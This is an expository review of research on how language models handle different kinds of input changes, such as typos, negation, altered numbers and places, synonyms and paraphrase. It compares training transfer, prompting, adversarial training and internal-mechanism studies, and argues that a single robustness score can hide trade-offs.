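### Training on one kind of change and testing on another

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, tested the first prediction. In their task, a model reads a table of facts about one subject and decides whether a statement is true, false or impossible to judge from the table. For a table about the comic series *Case Closed*, the edits include:

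- a character error, such as "wotte" for "wrote"
- a negation, "isn't a long-term comic series" for "is a long-term comic series"
- a different number, "over 10 years" for "over 5 years"
- a different place, "Shogakukan UK" for "Shogakukan Asia" as the publisher
- a paraphrase of the whole statement

Character errors and paraphrases normally leave the right answer the same, while the other three edits often change it.

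The researchers started with a RoBERTa model they had already fine-tuned on the task. They trained it further on 500 examples of one kind of edit, tested it on 1,000 examples of every kind, and repeated this for each kind. The first row of the table gives accuracy before the extra training, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Extra training | Unedited | Character errors | Paraphrase | Negation | Numbers | Places |
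|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 57.3% | 67.1% | 46.9% | 67.2% | 70.2% |
| Character errors | +2.6 | +1.9 | +1.2 | −3.2 | −2.9 | −4.2 |
| Paraphrase | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.3 | −6.1 | +3.1 | −2.4 |
| Negation | −5.8 | −4.5 | −4.7 | +25.0 | +2.4 | −0.5 |
| Numbers | −10.7 | −10.0 | −9.5 | +2.7 | +18.2 | +12.8 |
| Places | −16.9 | −9.9 | −13.6 | +7.0 | +17.4 | +15.9 |

If a single weakness were the cause, training on one kind of edit should have improved accuracy on the others. The table has 20 results in which the model was tested on a different kind of edit from the one it was trained on. Eight of these were losses and only three were gains, not counting changes of less than 4 points, which could be chance. Training on negation raised accuracy on negation by 25 points but lowered it on character errors. Training on character errors hardly improved accuracy even on character errors.

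The large gains between numbers and places may have come from the model learning to check details against the table more carefully. Or, if most of the altered numbers and places made the statements false, the model may have learned to answer "false" more often, which would also explain the heavy losses on unedited statements. Separate scores for true and false statements would show which explanation is right.

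The team also trained the model on several kinds of edit. The next table gives accuracy for three of these experiments, each of which used 500 examples of every kind it included. In the last row, the model trained on numbers first, then places, negation, paraphrase and finally character errors.

| Extra training | Unedited | Character errors | Paraphrase | Negation | Numbers | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
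| None | 72.7% | 57.3% | 67.1% | 46.9% | 67.2% | 70.2% |
| Negation, numbers and places, mixed | 58.0% | 47.8% | 53.9% | 68.0% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| All five, mixed | 72.6% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 82.0% | 80.5% |
| All five, one after another | 74.7% | 58.9% | 68.0% | 57.3% | 56.1% | 65.3% |

After training on one kind of change at a time, the model did worse on numbers than it had at the start. Training on a mixture of the kinds avoided this. Adding character errors and paraphrases to the mixture also prevented nearly all of the damage from training on the other three alone. The losses in the first table therefore don't mean that a model has to give up robustness to typos to handle negation. But even mixed training didn't improve the model's handling of character errors.

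The extra training also didn't help with a kind of edit the model had never seen. Gupta and colleagues swapped words in about 100 statements, as in "Josh Groban was inside born of the U.S." The model got 79% of these right before the extra training and 72% to 75% after various amounts of mixed training. They conclude that more mixed training improves robustness to unseen changes, but every version with mixed training scored below the original model. With so few statements, the drop could be due to chance.

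### Warning a model about one kind of change

For GPT-3.5, the team used prompts instead. Each prompt described one kind of edit and gave six worked examples, three of them with that edit. The table shows accuracy on 300 statements with each kind of edit.

| Prompt | Character errors | Paraphrase | Negation | Numbers | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.0% | 60.3% | 53.0% | 62.7% | 61.0% | 57.6% |
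| Six unedited examples | 63.0% | 68.0% | 69.6% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| About character errors | 67.6% | 67.6% | 65.3% | 66.0% | 69.0% | 67.1% |
| About paraphrase | 59.0% | 67.3% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| About negation | 60.3% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 58.0% | 59.6% | 61.2% |
| About numbers | 62.3% | 64.3% | 66.3% | 61.0% | 60.6% | 62.9% |
| About places | 62.6% | 64.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 62.1% |

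Gupta and colleagues compare these prompts with the one that had no examples, and conclude that a warning about one kind of edit prepares the model for others. It is fairer to compare them with the prompt that had six unedited examples, because worked examples help whatever they contain. Against that prompt, four of the five warnings lowered the average, and the warning about negation did worse even on negation. Only the warning about character errors seems to have helped more widely, and its advantage of 3 points could be due to chance.

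### Ignoring one change and missing another

RoBERTa and GPT-3.5 are old models, but the conflict between kinds of change also appears in a more direct test. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained models to ignore synonyms and then checked whether they also ignored antonyms, using the inference dataset MultiNLI. A program searched for synonyms that would wrongly change the model's answer, and for a single antonym that would wrongly leave it unchanged. The table shows how often the search succeeded against RoBERTa, so lower figures are better.

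| Training | Accuracy on unedited text | Synonym changes the answer | Antonym leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Synonyms chosen by attack (A2T) | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 87.2% | 27.3% | 38.7% |

SAFER made the model much more consistent when words were replaced with synonyms, but more likely to miss an antonym. A2T achieved about half of the improvement on synonyms with almost no change on antonyms, so improving one doesn't have to worsen the other.

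The method in the last row, which Chen and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = *α* × *d*(original, synonym version) + *β* × max(0, *m* − *d*(original, antonym version))

Here *d* is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and *α* and *β* set the weight of each part. The first part shrinks as the model represents the synonym version more like the original. The second shrinks as the representation of the antonym version moves away from that of the original, and reaches zero at distance *m*. The model therefore can't lower the penalty by treating all small changes alike. Nearly all of the improvement was on antonyms.

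Some antonyms don't change the right answer, so the figures in the last column are probably too high. But that wouldn't explain why SAFER raised them, because the antonyms were chosen the same way each time.

### Results from newer models

Training on noise has brought only small gains in newer models. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), Liu, Foundjem and colleagues fine-tuned six models on programming instructions that were either clean or had altered characters, words or sentences. The next table shows the percentage of problems that one of these models, StarCoderBase-1B, solved.

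| Fine-tuning | Clean problems | Altered characters | Altered words | Altered sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Clean instructions | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Altered characters | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Altered words | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Altered sentences | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

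Training on clean instructions produced most of the improvement, so much of the model's original difficulty had little to do with noise. The model did slightly worse on problems with altered words after training on altered characters than after training on clean instructions. The test has only 161 problems, so a gap of 2 or 3 points amounts to just a few problems.

Liu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the share of its clean score that a model loses when the problems are altered. Averaged over the six models, that share was 12.8% after training on clean text and 8.2% after training on altered text. But part of the improvement comes from lower clean scores. The models solved almost the same percentage of altered problems after both kinds of training, 26.3% and 26.8%.

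Different changes can also call for different remedies. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) edited the instructions for three classification tasks but not the texts to be classified. They tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 with edits chosen to do as much harm as possible. The figures are the share of accuracy lost.

| Remedy | Character edits | Replaced words |
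|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| The model corrects the instruction first | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Training to represent edited and clean instructions alike | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| A model trained on corrections rewrites it repeatedly | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Asking the model to correct the instruction removed about four fifths of the loss from character edits but only a quarter of the loss from replaced words. A misspelling shows where the error is and usually what the word should be, while a correctly spelled wrong word may show neither. The last remedy, which involved training on nearly 3,000 pairs of edited and clean texts, removed about three fifths of each loss. A single method can therefore work on both kinds of edit, but this doesn't show that learning to repair one teaches a model to repair the other.

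Even rewordings that mean the same thing can affect training differently. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, calculated how a model's weights would need to change to learn from each wording of a task. For 57% to 64% of the weights, whether the weight should go up or down depended on the wording, although the updates as a whole had broadly similar directions. Two methods designed to make models treat different wordings alike worked in training but not on new tasks.

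None of these newer experiments includes negation or changed names. Yoon and colleagues' negation training carried over to other benchmarks, but they tested it only on other negated questions. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained a current large model on one of the three kinds of change and tested it on the other two.

### Do the changes disturb the same parts of a model?

*How Perturbations Propagate*, by Chan and colleagues, provides the broadest comparison of internal effects. It traces six kinds of change through four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. The changes are random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. This study also leaves out negation and changed names, so it can show only whether different kinds of noise share internal effects.

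Two of the measures describe the representations in each layer of GPT-2. *Centered kernel alignment* compares the overall arrangement of a clean text's representations with that of the altered text's. Random characters and typos disturbed this arrangement the most, and shuffling disturbed it comparatively little. But misspellings also change the number of tokens, so the comparison often matches a token with the wrong counterpart, which causes part of the apparent disturbance.

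The other measure, *intrinsic dimension*, estimates how many independent directions the representations vary in. Heavy misspelling lowered it in the early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other change. Because these effects are opposite, misspelling and random tokens can't be the same disturbance at different strengths.

The changes have more similar effects on attention heads. *Induction heads* look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what followed it. Under all six changes, the more a head behaved like an induction head, the more its attention tended to spread out, with correlations from 0.27 for random characters to 0.61 for shuffling. However, almost any edit breaks up repeated passages, so most changes would affect these heads even if the resulting errors had different causes.

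To test which heads matter for the output, the team ran GPT-2 on altered text and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on the clean text. The replacements that best restored the model's predictions tended to be in *copying heads*, which make the model more likely to produce a token they attend to. The correlation between a head's copying score and how much replacing its output restored the predictions was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. The link remained after the team accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights. This is the best evidence in the study for a shared weak point, but the team couldn't apply the method to typos because it requires clean and altered texts with matching positions.

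Chan and colleagues also compared targeted and random substitutions at the same positions. The targeted method, HotFlip, uses the model's internal calculations to pick 50 replacement tokens that should make the text least predictable, then tries each one and keeps the one that does the most harm. When up to 30% of the tokens could be changed, GPT-2's improbability score rose from 3.9 to 11.0 with HotFlip and to 8.5 with random tokens. HotFlip also did more harm than random substitution in the other five models. Since the number and position of the edits were the same, the difference comes from the choice of replacement.

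### One weakness or several?

The transfer results suggest that the three kinds of change don't share a single weakness, but they don't prove it. Training on five hundred examples may teach a model a surface cue for one kind of edit without repairing a deeper fault that also affects other kinds. Good transfer wouldn't prove a common cause either, because a bias towards answering "false" could also produce it.

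Earlier findings on where errors arise also suggest separate causes. Busigin and Pinter found that models put broken words back together in the first 30% of their layers. Zhou and colleagues traced many negation errors to attention in the second half. These studies used different prompts, so a better test would give one model the same questions with a typo, a new name or a "not". Researchers could then restore the same attention heads in each case and see whether fixing one kind of error also fixes the others.

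Some factors affect how models handle several kinds of change, but not always in the same direction. When models were more confident in their original answer, they made fewer errors after rewording in Hu and colleagues' tests, but repeated that answer more often after negation in Yoon and colleagues' tests. Training that only makes answers more stable could also lead models to keep an answer when the meaning has changed, as happened with SAFER on antonyms.

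### Why one robustness score can mislead

A single average can hide this kind of trade-off. When Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on negation, numbers and places, its average accuracy over the five kinds of edit rose by 6.2 points. But the model's accuracy fell by 9.5 points on character errors, 13.2 on paraphrases and 14.7 on unedited statements. Anyone choosing by the average would have picked this version over the original, even for users who make many typos and rarely write "not".

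The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of models for a single kind of change. With typos in 30% of the characters, the GPT-2 models looked more robust than the Qwen2.5 models by the improbability score, which rose about 0.5 less, but slightly less robust by how much their continuations changed. The two families also split text into different tokens, so their improbability scores aren't strictly comparable.

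Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, compared their own training method with an older one, SMART, on summaries of biomedical papers. Which method does better on typos depends on the weights in their combined score. Typos in the papers changed the overlap with reference summaries by 32% for their method and 5% for SMART. But their method's summaries stayed much closer in meaning to the ones it wrote from clean text than SMART's did. The combined score gives 80% of the weight to closeness in meaning, which favours their method. Giving that weight to overlap instead would put SMART ahead on typos. Li and colleagues also warn that a score for a whole summary can miss a change in one important name or conclusion.

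A combined score is reasonable when its weights reflect a particular use. In an invented example, Model A gives wrong answers to 2% of questions with typos and 40% of negated ones, while Model B gets 8% and 10% wrong.

| Share of altered questions | Model A, wrong answers | Model B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% typos, 5% negation | 3.9% | 8.1% |
| 50% typos, 50% negation | 21.0% | 9.0% |

Model A is better for the first group of users and Model B for the second, unless errors on negated questions are much more serious. Readers can work this out only if a study publishes the separate figures. Ismailov and Asanova similarly recommend measuring "differential sensitivity", meaning whether a model stays steady under harmless noise but responds when an edit changes the task.
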